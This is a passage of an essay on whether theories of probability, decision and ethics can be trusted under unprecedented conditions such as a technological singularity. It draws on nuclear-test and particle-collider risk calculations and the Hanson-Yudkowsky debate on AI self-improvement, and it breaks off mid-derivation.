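# Whether theories of probability, decision and morality can be tested for unprecedented conditions

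## The claim and what testing such a theory would mean

Theories of probability, decision and morality are normative, meaning they concern what people ought to believe, choose or do, regardless of whether they actually do. People developed these theories from ordinary human cases. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat started the mathematics of probability in the seventeenth century, in letters about a game of chance. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, illustrated one of its basic rules with a businessman deciding whether to buy property before a presidential election. Moral philosophers have written mostly about promises, debts, punishments and rescues among people who each live one life in one body.

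Some writers doubt that theories with this background would hold in a technological singularity, a hypothetical period in which machines smarter than people drive change too fast and too deep for existing models of society to predict. Spelled out, the doubt runs as follows:

1. What supports these theories is their success on human-scale cases.
2. A singularity would bring unprecedented conditions, meaning conditions that differ from all recorded cases in the kind of event, the scale of the stakes or the kind of agent involved.
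3. Success on one range of cases is no evidence about cases that differ from them in kind.
4. So no existing case tests the theories under those conditions, and nobody should trust them there.

The last line concludes both that no test exists and that nobody should trust the theories. The first conclusion can be true and the second false, because something other than past cases may support the theories. Extrapolation, the use of a theory outside the range of cases on which people have checked it, is routine in engineering and medicine, though it sometimes fails badly. Opponents of the argument mostly attack premise 1, on the ground that general reasoning supports the theories whatever the cases, or premise 3, on the ground that a well-checked theory can carry over to new conditions. Premise 2 also has critics, such as Thorstad (2022), who argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that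 the expected runaway in machine intelligence rests on implausible assumptions about growth. But premise 2 requires only that unprecedented conditions be possible, and some of them could arise without a runaway.

### From failed forecasts to failed ethics

The best-known early statement of the claim is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. It described the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded", by which Vinge mainly meant forecasting models. Vinge argued that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if" simulations in their heads, and that machines running such simulations much faster still would open a regime as far from the human past as humans are from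 the lower animals. As evidence that this limit on forecasting was already visible, he cited science-fiction writers, whose job is to extrapolate and who kept arriving at futures they could not describe.

Vinge turned to morality only near the end. He wrote that the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds with only thin channels of communication between them. That assumption would fail if pieces of a self could be copied and merged. He still expected some notions of ethics to apply, and suggested as an early hint of them a rule he credited to the statistician I. J. Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you.

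Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Vinge answered them. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Bostrom's comment, *Singularity and Predictability*, at length. Bostrom doubted that the future past a singularity would be unpredictable. He predicted that a superintelligence would start to colonise space, in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he thought economic rationality would make some of their behaviour foreseeable. And since humans would build the first such machines, or become them, he expected the builders' values to narrow the possible futures to a fairly small number. He also pointed out that anyone convinced the future was totally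 unpredictable would have no reason to steer the singularity in any direction, because they would have no idea where a present action might lead.

This is a good answer about forecasting, but a weaker answer to the doubt about normative theories, because it draws on one of them, economic rationality. Economists developed this theory of choice for human traders, and Bostrom applies it to agents that nobody has observed.

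In his replies Vinge retreated to a milder claim, that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. By "singularity" he had meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a follow-up message to the mailing list, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Later writers were more exact about what humans could predict or understand. Yampolskiy gives a short proof that no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the machine, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But the proof covers only particular actions. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew that it would try to win, even though they did not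 know its next move. Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, adds an argument from computer science. Above a certain threshold every computing machine can simulate every other, though at different speeds, so a human might follow the history of a faster mind by playing it in extreme slow motion.

David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University, explicitly applied the claim to judging whether a mind's life is worth living, which is a different task from following its history. *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2011) considers posthumans, biological or artificial descendants of humans who are no longer human because of technical alteration. Such beings might not experience themselves as subjects who persist through time, and Roden argues that it would then be problematic to extend Kantianism, liberalism or virtue ethics to their lives. *The Disconnection Thesis*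 (Roden 2013) turns this into a double bind: people have a duty to assess what their technology may produce, and ignoring the prospect of posthumans would be irresponsible, but people may be unable to assess them. If the bind is real, there may be no principles for judging the largest long-term results of current technology. The only way to evaluate the posthuman condition would be to witness it, so Roden infers that humans have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them.

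So Roden does name a test, but its result would come after the decision it was supposed to inform. His inference also depends on the normative principle that an interest in understanding something gives one an interest in bringing it about. This principle is plausible for most inquiries, but it is no better tested for posthumans than the theories he sets aside. Roden dismisses precaution because it requires knowledge of the worst case, yet he lists the rapid extinction of all humans among the possibilities, which seems enough to justify caution.

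### Goertzel's argument from track records

Vinge and Roden say little about the rules of probability and choice. The doubt about those rules came up in a January 2012 dialogue between Luke Muehlhauser and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who both took a singularity seriously. Muehlhauser then headed the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the safety of advanced AI. He asked Goertzel whether he had reason to reject the laws of logic, probability theory and decision theory. Muehlhauser called his own method "technical rationality", by which he meant those laws together with the psychology of how people fall short of them.

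Goertzel contrasted it with the "semi-formal" reasoning of ordinary science. Semi-formal reasoning had produced science, mathematics and technology, and so had earned some respect. Technical rationality had no such track record, that is, no history of past answers that anyone could compare with what happened, and Goertzel thought heavy scepticism was the scientific response. (Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 over a similar matter, the trust due to untested abstractions.)

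Muehlhauser replied that science had succeeded because it came closer than faith or tradition to ideal Bayesian reasoning. An ideal Bayesian reasoner holds credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1, and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Goertzel thought Muehlhauser's explanation was naive about the history of science. To settle the point, someone would have to find historical cases in which scientists did better the closer they kept to the rules of probability. Until then, Muehlhauser is crediting the theory with successes that most scientists achieved without using it.

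The record of semi-formal reasoning also consists of human-scale cases, so it gives Goertzel no special reason to trust that method after a singularity. He seems to have accepted this, since he declined to assert anything with confidence about a machine vastly more intelligent than himself.

### What makes a case different in kind

Goertzel also raised David Hume's problem of induction, which is that any argument that past patterns will continue must already assume that they will. This problem applies to everyday predictions as much as to predictions about a singularity. A critic who trusts the theories in everyday life but not after a singularity therefore needs a further reason, which in the argument above has to be the claim that the two "differ in kind".

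One such reason is underdetermination, where several theories fit all existing data equally well but disagree about new cases. Suppose a driver has car park receipts for £2 for one hour, £4 for two and £6 for three. They fit the rules "£2 an hour" and "£2 an hour, up to £10 a day" equally well, but a 24-hour stay would cost £48 under the first rule and £10 under the second. More receipts for short stays would not help the driver choose between the rules, but the sign at the entrance or some knowledge of how car parks set their prices might.

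Physicists often have information of that other sort. A comment on Nick Szabo's *Beware Pascal's Scams* gives the example of perpetual-motion machines. Engineers can reject a design that nobody has tried, because robust general laws rule out all such machines. The commenter thought we lack comparable knowledge for many questions about safe AI.

How far the car park resembles a singularity depends on what is new about the case. When the type of event is new, forecasters lack the past frequencies they would normally use to estimate its probability. When the scale is new, the type of choice is familiar but the stakes are larger. In many theories, people should compare options by expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Gamblers and insurers have used that rule on sums of money for centuries, but that experience does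 not show whether it suits a gamble with the survival of a species. A new kind of agent, such as Vinge's minds that copy and merge, violates an assumption so ordinary that most theories leave it unstated: one person has one set of beliefs, makes one choice and lives with the result.

A singularity might combine all these kinds of novelty, but they also occur separately. The first test of an atomic bomb was a new event, but the physicists who had to judge its dangers had ordinary minds.

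### Testing a theory of what one ought to do

Data do not refute a normative theory in the way they refute a physical one. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted how much starlight would bend near the Sun, and a measurement of no bending would have been strong evidence against it. A theory of rational credence makes no such prediction. If people's credences break its rules, the people may be at fault rather than the theory. If a forecaster gives rain a credence of 0.1 and it rains, the forecast may still have been reasonable, since events with a probability of 0.1 happen about one time in ten. Similarly, someone who declines an even-money bet on rolling a six has chosen well, even if the die comes up six.

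A track record over many cases does provide some evidence. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a credence of 0.7, about seventy should happen. If forty do, the forecaster is poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often the events occur. Decision rules allow a looser comparison between people who follow a rule and people who don't, provided everyone agrees on what counts as doing well. This comparison fails in ethics, because calling an outcome a success already assumes a moral view. A track record also requires many cases with known results, which unprecedented conditions by definition cannot supply in advance.

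Coherence arguments do not depend on past cases. According to a coherence argument, anyone who breaks certain rules of probability or choice accepts a combination of bets that is sure to lose, called a "Dutch book", or violates an axiom of rationality. Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not. She then values a ticket that pays £1 if it rains at 60p, and a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry at 60p too. A bookmaker sells her both for £1.20. Exactly one of them will pay, so she loses 20p whatever the weather. If her credences were both 0.4, she would think it fair to sell the two tickets for 80p, and would again lose 20p because she would have to pay out £1. In general, if her credences in a statement and in its negation are *p* and *q*, she stands to lose the difference between *p* + *q* and 1. She is safe from this kind of Dutch book only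 when the two add up to 1, as the rules of probability require.

The argument requires only that credences be consistent. A credence of 0.99 in rain and 0.01 in a dry day meets this requirement, even in the Sahara. The argument also assumes that Anna will bet at these prices, take both tickets together, and be around to collect, but nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Defenders can answer that the bets only illustrate an existing fault, which is that Anna values a certain £1 at £1.20 when it is split between two tickets.

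Richard Cox, a physicist, reached the same rules without any betting. He assumed that a single number measures how plausible a statement is on the available information, that these numbers vary sensibly with the evidence, and that when a reasoner can work out a plausibility by several routes, every route gives the same answer. For example, a reasoner can work out the plausibility of "rain and wind tomorrow" by multiplying 0.5 for rain by 0.4 for wind if it rains, or 0.25 for wind by 0.8 for rain if it is windy. Both routes give 0.2. Someone who replaced the 0.8 with 0.6 would get 0.15 by the second route, and so would have two different plausibilities for the same statement. Cox's theorem is that, given some technical conditions, plausibilities that meet these demands obey the ordinary laws of probability, perhaps on a different scale. For choice, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved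 in 1947 that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some measure of how good the outcomes are.

None of these proofs has a premise about human beings, the size of the stakes, or whether an event has happened before, which is the argument for applying the rules in unprecedented conditions. Some people hold this view very firmly. *The Credence Assumption*, an essay against it, quotes Yudkowsky's description of the rules as "inviolable on pain of paradox", though the essay does not object to using probability as a practical tool. A valid proof supports its conclusion only to the extent that its axioms are credible, and confidence in axioms comes partly from nobody having found a good objection to them. Aaronson remarks that a lack of counterarguments to a prediction about the far future counts for less the further ahead the prediction looks.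 The same caution seems right for axioms that people have examined only with human reasoners in mind.

Goertzel objected to Muehlhauser that the axioms do not fit even present-day reasoners, because only a mind with arbitrarily large computing power could make every route to a conclusion agree. A hundred yes-or-no statements allow 2<sup>100</sup> combinations of true and false, about 10<sup>30</sup>, and in the worst case a reasoner would have to search a large share of them to check whether its credences are consistent. Goertzel concluded that the theorems are irrelevant to real minds except as inspiration. Muehlhauser answered that probability theory is an ideal which finite beings can approximate. Goertzel replied that no theorem identifies the best way to reason when computing power is very limited, so it is an act of faith to assume that the best way is to imitate the probability rules.

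Goertzel looks right on this last point. Anna can repair her two probabilities of 0.6 in endlessly many ways, and some repairs, such as assigning 0.99 to rain in the Sahara, would leave her coherent but worse informed than before. Muehlhauser's ideal still has a more modest use, because once Anna notices the two figures, she knows that at least one has to change. The objection has little to do with singularities, since it already applies to everyone, and a machine with far more computing power than a person might come closer to meeting the axioms than any human does.

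The remaining test is whether a theory fits people's judgements about cases. Philosophers draw out these judgements with thought experiments, which are imagined cases. For example, a theory that doctors ought to do whatever saves the most lives implies that a surgeon should kill one healthy visitor and give the organs to five dying patients. Most people judge that to be wrong, so a defender of the theory has to revise it or explain why the judgement is mistaken. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm used a series of thought experiments to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify, which matters to anyone who plans to give a self-improving machine its goals.

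Because an imagined case can have any content, this test can be extended to merged minds and galactic stakes. But nobody has checked whether people's verdicts are reliable in such cases. People judge the surgeon's case using long experience with hospitals, trust, and patients who want to go on living. They draw on the same experience to judge a merged mind, though it may have no bearing there. Roden suspects that if posthumans differed from humans as much as humans differ from other primates, humans might be unable to evaluate posthuman lives fairly. Where moral theories agree about the surgeon but disagree about merged minds, philosophers would have to use those unchecked verdicts to choose between them.

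## Nuclear tests and particle colliders as calculations without precedent

Physicists have several times had to decide whether to run an experiment under conditions that nobody had observed, when a mistake might in principle have killed everyone. They relied on laws they had checked only at lower temperatures or energies. Premise 3 of the argument above is that success on familiar cases is no evidence about cases that differ in kind. If extrapolations like the physicists' can be sound, that premise is too strong. But a theory of choice or morality may lack whatever made those extrapolations sound.

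### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the surrounding air until nitrogen nuclei began to fuse. The energy released could then heat the neighbouring air enough to fuse as well, spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated the chance as very low, as Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). J. Robert Oppenheimer consulted Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, and they concluded that they needed experiments to rule it out. When the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

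Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a secret report a year after the test. They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to a heated region of air with the rate at which electrons in that region lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than the electrons lose it.

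To calculate the gain, the three had to guess how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, and they guessed high. In one version they assumed a reaction whenever two nuclei touched. They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), as much as the most productive kind they considered likely. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". It stayed above 1 at every temperature but fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees.

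Physicists made the missing measurements in the 1950s, using an accelerator that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built for the purpose. They found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

The report gives no probability of disaster. If its physics is right, the fire cannot start, so any remaining risk comes from doubt about the physics. The report leaves open a remote chance that air might burn in a more complicated way than the one modelled, and it calls for further work. But Compton reportedly gave a figure in an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, telling her that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any calculation had produced this number. He asked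 Bethe through an intermediary, and Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

### Castle Bravo

Nine years later, bomb designers seriously underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested it at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, under the name Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, gives the prediction as a best guess of 6 megatons within a range of 4 to 8. The explosion was about two and a half times that best guess and nearly twice the top of the range. Its fallout overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation, according to Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (2013).

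The usual explanation is that the designers missed a large source of energy in the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. Most natural lithium is lithium-7, whose nucleus can break apart when a fast neutron hits it. This releases another neutron and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Physicists had barely studied this reaction before the test, and between March and July 1954 their estimate of how often it occurs rose more than sixfold.

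That explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that in modern calculations at Los Alamos, lithium-7 contributes only a minor part of Bravo's yield. At their request, a colleague at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, ran the problem on that laboratory's own computer codes and got similar results. They suspect that the designers misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme conditions, but say that nobody may ever fully understand the error. Their paper does not give the detailed figures, so outsiders have to trust the two laboratories, though neither has an obvious motive to reopen a question that seemed settled.

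This is more worrying for anyone who hopes to extrapolate safely than the lithium story. If the error came from an overlooked reaction, experts could at least try to list the reactions more carefully. But if Bates and Chadwick are right, experts who had already tested a hydrogen bomb got the yield wrong by a factor of two and a half, and many of their successors accepted the wrong explanation for decades.

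An error of that size would also have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6. The ignition argument could withstand it because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller erred towards overstating the danger wherever a quantity was in doubt, and because their factor of 1.6 applied only at temperatures that no bomb came near. The Bravo designers, by contrast, wanted a best estimate, which can be too high or too low.

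### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders accelerate particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven or the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN might destroy the Earth. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three ways this might happen. Empty space might not be in its lowest energy state, and a collision could tip it into a lower one that would spread at the speed of light and leave nothing alive. A collision could create a "strangelet", a clump of an unfamiliar form of matter that converts every nucleus it absorbs. Or it could create a small black hole that swallows the planet.

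The main reply is that similar collisions have occurred naturally for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, strike both of them and the stars, many with more energy than any collider can reach. This argument is attractive because it does not require anyone to know what happens in such a collision, as long as the natural and artificial collisions are alike.

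When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, the debris flies on at high speed and may do no harm, but two collider beams that meet head-on can leave slow debris, which is more likely to react with ordinary matter. Arnon Dar and two colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that hit one another in open space. Strangelets from those collisions would slow down, end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them, and astronomers do not see enough exploding stars for this to happen often. From this they calculated that running RHIC carried a risk of less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that if each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had even a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%.

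Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in the safety argument in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Observers always find that their own planet has survived, however common such disasters are, because destroyed planets have no observers. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with evidence about when planets form, and estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. Their result supported the original conclusion that the collider was safe, but Brookhaven had relied on a flawed argument when it started the machine.

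The physicists also misread their own results, which were upper bounds on the risk. Wit Busza and three colleagues, who reviewed RHIC's safety, wrote that bounds as high as about 1 in 10,000 over the machine's ten-year life left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent objected. Dar and his colleagues calculated a bound of two in a hundred million over ten years and wrote that RHIC could therefore run safely for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and 50 million times the bound is 1, so the bound allows a high probability that the machine would destroy the Earth within that time.

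For black holes at the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano built a case in layers, which Ord and colleagues summarise:

- Several different physical theories imply that such small black holes would decay almost at once.
- If they were stable, cosmic rays would have made them too, and those with an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. Only black holes that quickly lose their charge could make a collider more dangerous than cosmic rays, and current physics suggests that stable ones could not do this.
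- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end first, or grow fast enough to have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a risk below 10<sup>-40</sup>.

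### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues argue that nobody should take such a number at face value. A calculation gives the probability of disaster on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. Call the disaster X and the soundness of the argument A, and read the vertical bar as "given". The rules of probability then say:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

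Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.000000001 × 0.999 to the total risk, or just under one in a billion. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the reported risk were 10<sup>-40</sup>, the total would still be about one in a million.

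There is some evidence for the one in a thousand chance of a flaw. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that if every journal faced the scrutiny that leading journals do, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues divide a sound argument into an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, each of which can fail. For example, Lord Kelvin's theory left out radioactive heat, then unknown, when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years. They cite Castle Bravo as an example of a failed model because they accepted the lithium-7 explanation. The prediction did fail, but it is no longer clear that the model was at fault.

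The risk of disaster given a flaw is much harder to defend. Ord and colleagues themselves say that people have very little idea what it is, yet the answer depends almost entirely on it. With the other two numbers held fixed:

| Risk of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
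| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

A critic can object that "flawed" covers both minor slips and errors that leave an argument worthless. Most slips in a long paper would not change its conclusion, so anyone who counts every slip as a flaw should assign a very low probability to disaster given a flaw. Anyone who counts only errors that leave the argument worthless can assign a higher probability to disaster, but such errors are rarer. It would be a mistake to multiply the high probability of a slip by the high probability of disaster given a worthless argument.

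Even if an argument for a collider's safety is worthless, the rest of physics still bears on how likely a disaster is. Kent sets out three conditions for a strangelet to destroy the Earth: stable strange matter has to exist, some of it has to be negatively charged, and the collider has to be able to make it. He regards the remaining steps as plausible if those three hold. If each condition has a one in ten chance, given the ones before, the probability that all three hold is one in a thousand. If each has a one in a hundred chance, it is one in a million. There is no record of similar cases to show which guess is better.

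Whether the LHC's risk is acceptable depends heavily on this guess. "Probing the Improbable" supposes that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives and grants, for the sake of argument, a chance of only one in ten thousand that the safety case is flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. The paper calls it "overly bold" to assume this without a substantive argument. Yet its own worked example had put the risk at one in a thousand, or 0.1%, which is below that limit.

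They answer some other objections well. One is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. That is true of middling estimates, but nearly all the alternatives to an estimate of one in a billion are higher. Another is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that, with no known mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risks from AI, adds that rough expert estimates are unavoidable in risk management, because doing nothing is also a choice.

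On this evidence, I would not treat one in a million as an estimate of anything. The formula does establish that a very small calculated risk is not enough to show that an experiment is very safe. The experiment's defenders also need a reason to think that disaster would be unlikely if they had made a mistake.

Independent arguments help supply that reason. If three unrelated arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, all three are flawed only one time in a billion. But the layers of the LHC case come from the same two physicists and share some physics. If there is a one in ten thousand chance of a mistake that affects every layer, the chance that they all fail is at least that high, however many layers of the same kind are added.

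### When to stop checking

Further checks take time and money and never remove all doubt, so someone has to decide when to stop. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, calls this the problem of knowledge gaps, where people have to make a decision but lack relevant facts. Drug regulators handle such gaps by setting a standard of evidence. Nobody can prove that the standard is exactly right, but at some point reaching a decision matters more than being more certain.

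Munthe argues that this solution fails when the possible harm is the end of humanity, because any delay seems justified if it avoids that. Each such risk would then take up every available resource. To prevent this, a theory has to limit what he calls the price of precaution: the resources spent on investigating, the risks that the investigation itself creates, and the benefits that people forgo in the meantime.

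Munthe offers two ways to limit an investigation. One is to identify an amount of investigation that is "good enough", beyond which further spending becomes much harder to justify. This standard would have to be absolute, because any limited effort looks inadequate compared with extinction, and Munthe concedes that nobody has worked out what it is. He slightly prefers the practical rule of setting an investigation's end points before it starts. People are reluctant to begin open-ended projects and to abandon them once begun, so he thinks a somewhat arbitrary end point is better than none.

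Kent also wants limits set in advance, but on the risk itself. He calculates that consistency with official policy on radiation hazards would require a catastrophe risk of no more than about 10<sup>-15</sup> per year. If a safety case has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, it can meet that limit only if the risk given a flaw is below one in a trillion, and nobody knows how to show that. A team can meet Munthe's end points because they limit effort, but reaching one does not settle whether the team should switch the machine on.

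### What carried the physics over

Burning the whole atmosphere would have been new, but the components of the event were familiar. Physicists could fuse nitrogen a few nuclei at a time in an accelerator and put the measured rate into the same comparison. That comparison relied on the conservation of energy, which holds at every temperature examined. For the colliders, cosmic rays were a natural but imperfect analogue. Castle Bravo's components were also familiar, but its designers still got the yield wrong, so knowing the parts does not guarantee an accurate prediction of the whole.

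The checks that physicists could do piece by piece support their confidence, and the safe outcomes add very little to that evidence. The probability of survival is 0.999999999 if the risk is one in a billion and 0.999 if it is one in a thousand. Survival therefore favours the smaller figure by a ratio of only about 1.001 to 1.

It is hard to check a norm that way. Breaking a gamble with the whole species into billions of gambles with single lives, for which people already have rules, assumes that the loss of humanity is simply the sum of the individual deaths, which is one of the things in dispute. Coherence, like a conservation law, applies at any scale, but it rules out much less. It allows any credence in a particular fire that energy conservation, together with the reaction rates, excluded.

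The physicists also had to decide how much risk to accept, which their physics could not determine. Compton reportedly set the limit at three in a million, while Kent's comparison with radiation policy gives a limit of 10<sup>-15</sup> per year. The first figure is three billion times the second. Compton was deciding in wartime, which may justify some of the difference, but no accelerator experiment could show which limit is right.

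## The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate on testing theories about the future

Physicists could check parts of their disaster calculations in an accelerator, but people who forecast a singularity must rely mostly on history. In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks on their shared blog about how to use that history. They later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

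Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI that could improve its own design would use each improvement to make the next, and so leave humans far behind very quickly. Yudkowsky expected this, and called it "foom". Hanson expected any speed-up to spread through the world economy instead of staying inside one machine. Neither could point to a self-improving AI, so much of the argument was about which theories to trust without one. They called these theories "abstractions", meaning general concepts that group different cases together so that people can reason from one case to another.

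### Hanson's rule

In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson argued that new abstractions are far too easy to invent, so people should test them on nearby matters, where data are plentiful, and use only the ones that work there to think about distant matters. Companies sometimes asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said yes, but that anyone who doubted the markets should test them on topics where many similar forecasts come due within a short time.

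Hanson's rule conflicts with premise 3 of the argument against the theories. He thought success on familiar cases was usually the best evidence anyone had about unfamiliar ones.

Hanson's nearby case for self-improvement was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools, and then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why an AI's self-improvement would run away if Engelbart's had not. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had never made his team fast enough at inventing further tools.

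Yudkowsky then applied the rule to a past case. He asked which abstractions, tested on the evidence available before humans existed, would have let an observer of life on Earth predict what human intelligence was about to do. Hanson conceded that such an observer might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job.

That is a serious concession, since the arrival of humans is one of the few past events that resembles a singularity. But it does not make untested abstractions more reliable, because an observer free to use them could have forecast the rise of octopuses as confidently as the rise of humans. Hanson's rule reduces the risk of false forecasts, but a forecaster who follows it will miss some true ones.

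### When several theories fit the same history

Yudkowsky's main objection was that past events usually fit more than one abstraction. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* he described two ways to predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. You can note that Socrates is human and that other humans who drank it died. If you know that a chemical in hemlock disrupts the junction between nerves and muscles, you can also predict his death without ever having seen anyone drink it. Hanson had put human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one class of sudden jumps in growth. Yudkowsky thought choosing this class came close to assuming the conclusion, and that only causal reasoning, like the chemistry of hemlock, could justify the choice. Hanson replied that his concepts came from the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades.

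Yudkowsky took an example from that field in *Underconstrained Abstractions*. Some economists suppose that people make new ideas by combining old ones, say three at a time. A stock of 100 ideas then allows 161,700 combinations, far more than anyone could explore, so growth depends on the number of people exploring them. Any other theory in which ideas outnumber the people available to exploit them would fit the growth data just as well. The data therefore underdetermine the theory, which limits how far a forecaster can rely on a field's approval of a model. Decades of testing support the parts of the model that the tests used, and the forecaster may need a different part.

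Hanson answered that he at least relied on such fields where he could, while Yudkowsky was asking people to believe new theories of his own. Yudkowsky had asserted, for instance, that natural selection did not run into diminishing returns when it built bigger brains. Hanson asked whether any literature supported this. Yudkowsky knew of none, but pointed out that human brains are only four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Hanson thought this was far from sufficient evidence.

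Yudkowsky then asked which vetted abstraction could predict how chip-making would have gone if computers had been able to run human-level researchers from 1970 onwards. Hanson offered his own paper, which added machine workers to a standard growth model. Yudkowsky objected that the machines in it became cheaper but never thought faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions could be added to a standard model before it stopped being vetted. Hanson gave no criterion. He said that the simplest models lump together the number of workers, their hours and their thinking speed, though he granted that a model could reasonably treat speed separately. So Hanson was also extrapolating, from a tested model to an untested variant.

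Hanson still gives this advice in a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, where he calls the lack of vetting his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He suggests trying abstract claims on examples and comparing the conclusions of related abstractions that apply to the same thing. He also trusts academics more than informal groups, because academics challenge proposed abstractions and often reject them. One reader commented that respected scholars also ran medicine before the twentieth century and physics before the seventeenth, and got most of it wrong until they tied their ideas to experiments or proofs. If the reader is right, the number of people who have examined an abstraction matters less than whether they had any way to find out that it was false.

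### Two readings of Moore's law

Yudkowsky's best example of the problem is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he treated it as a law that computing speed doubles every 18 months. He asked whether speed doubles with every 18 months of calendar time or with every 18 months of thought by researchers. Human brains run at a constant speed, so 18 months of thought has always taken 18 months of calendar time, and history fits both readings.

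The readings give different predictions if the researchers are software running on the chips they design. On the calendar reading, speed still doubles every 18 months, so it rises fourfold in 36 months. On the thinking-time reading, the first doubling also takes 18 months, but the researchers then think twice as fast. They finish the next 18 months of thought in 9 months, the next in 4.5, and so on. These intervals add up to 36 months, so speed grows without limit by month 36.

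In symbols, let *t* be calendar time and *y* the thinking time that the researchers have built up. Speed is the rate at which thinking time accumulates, d*y*/d*t*, and on the thinking-time reading it grows exponentially with *y*. In suitable units,

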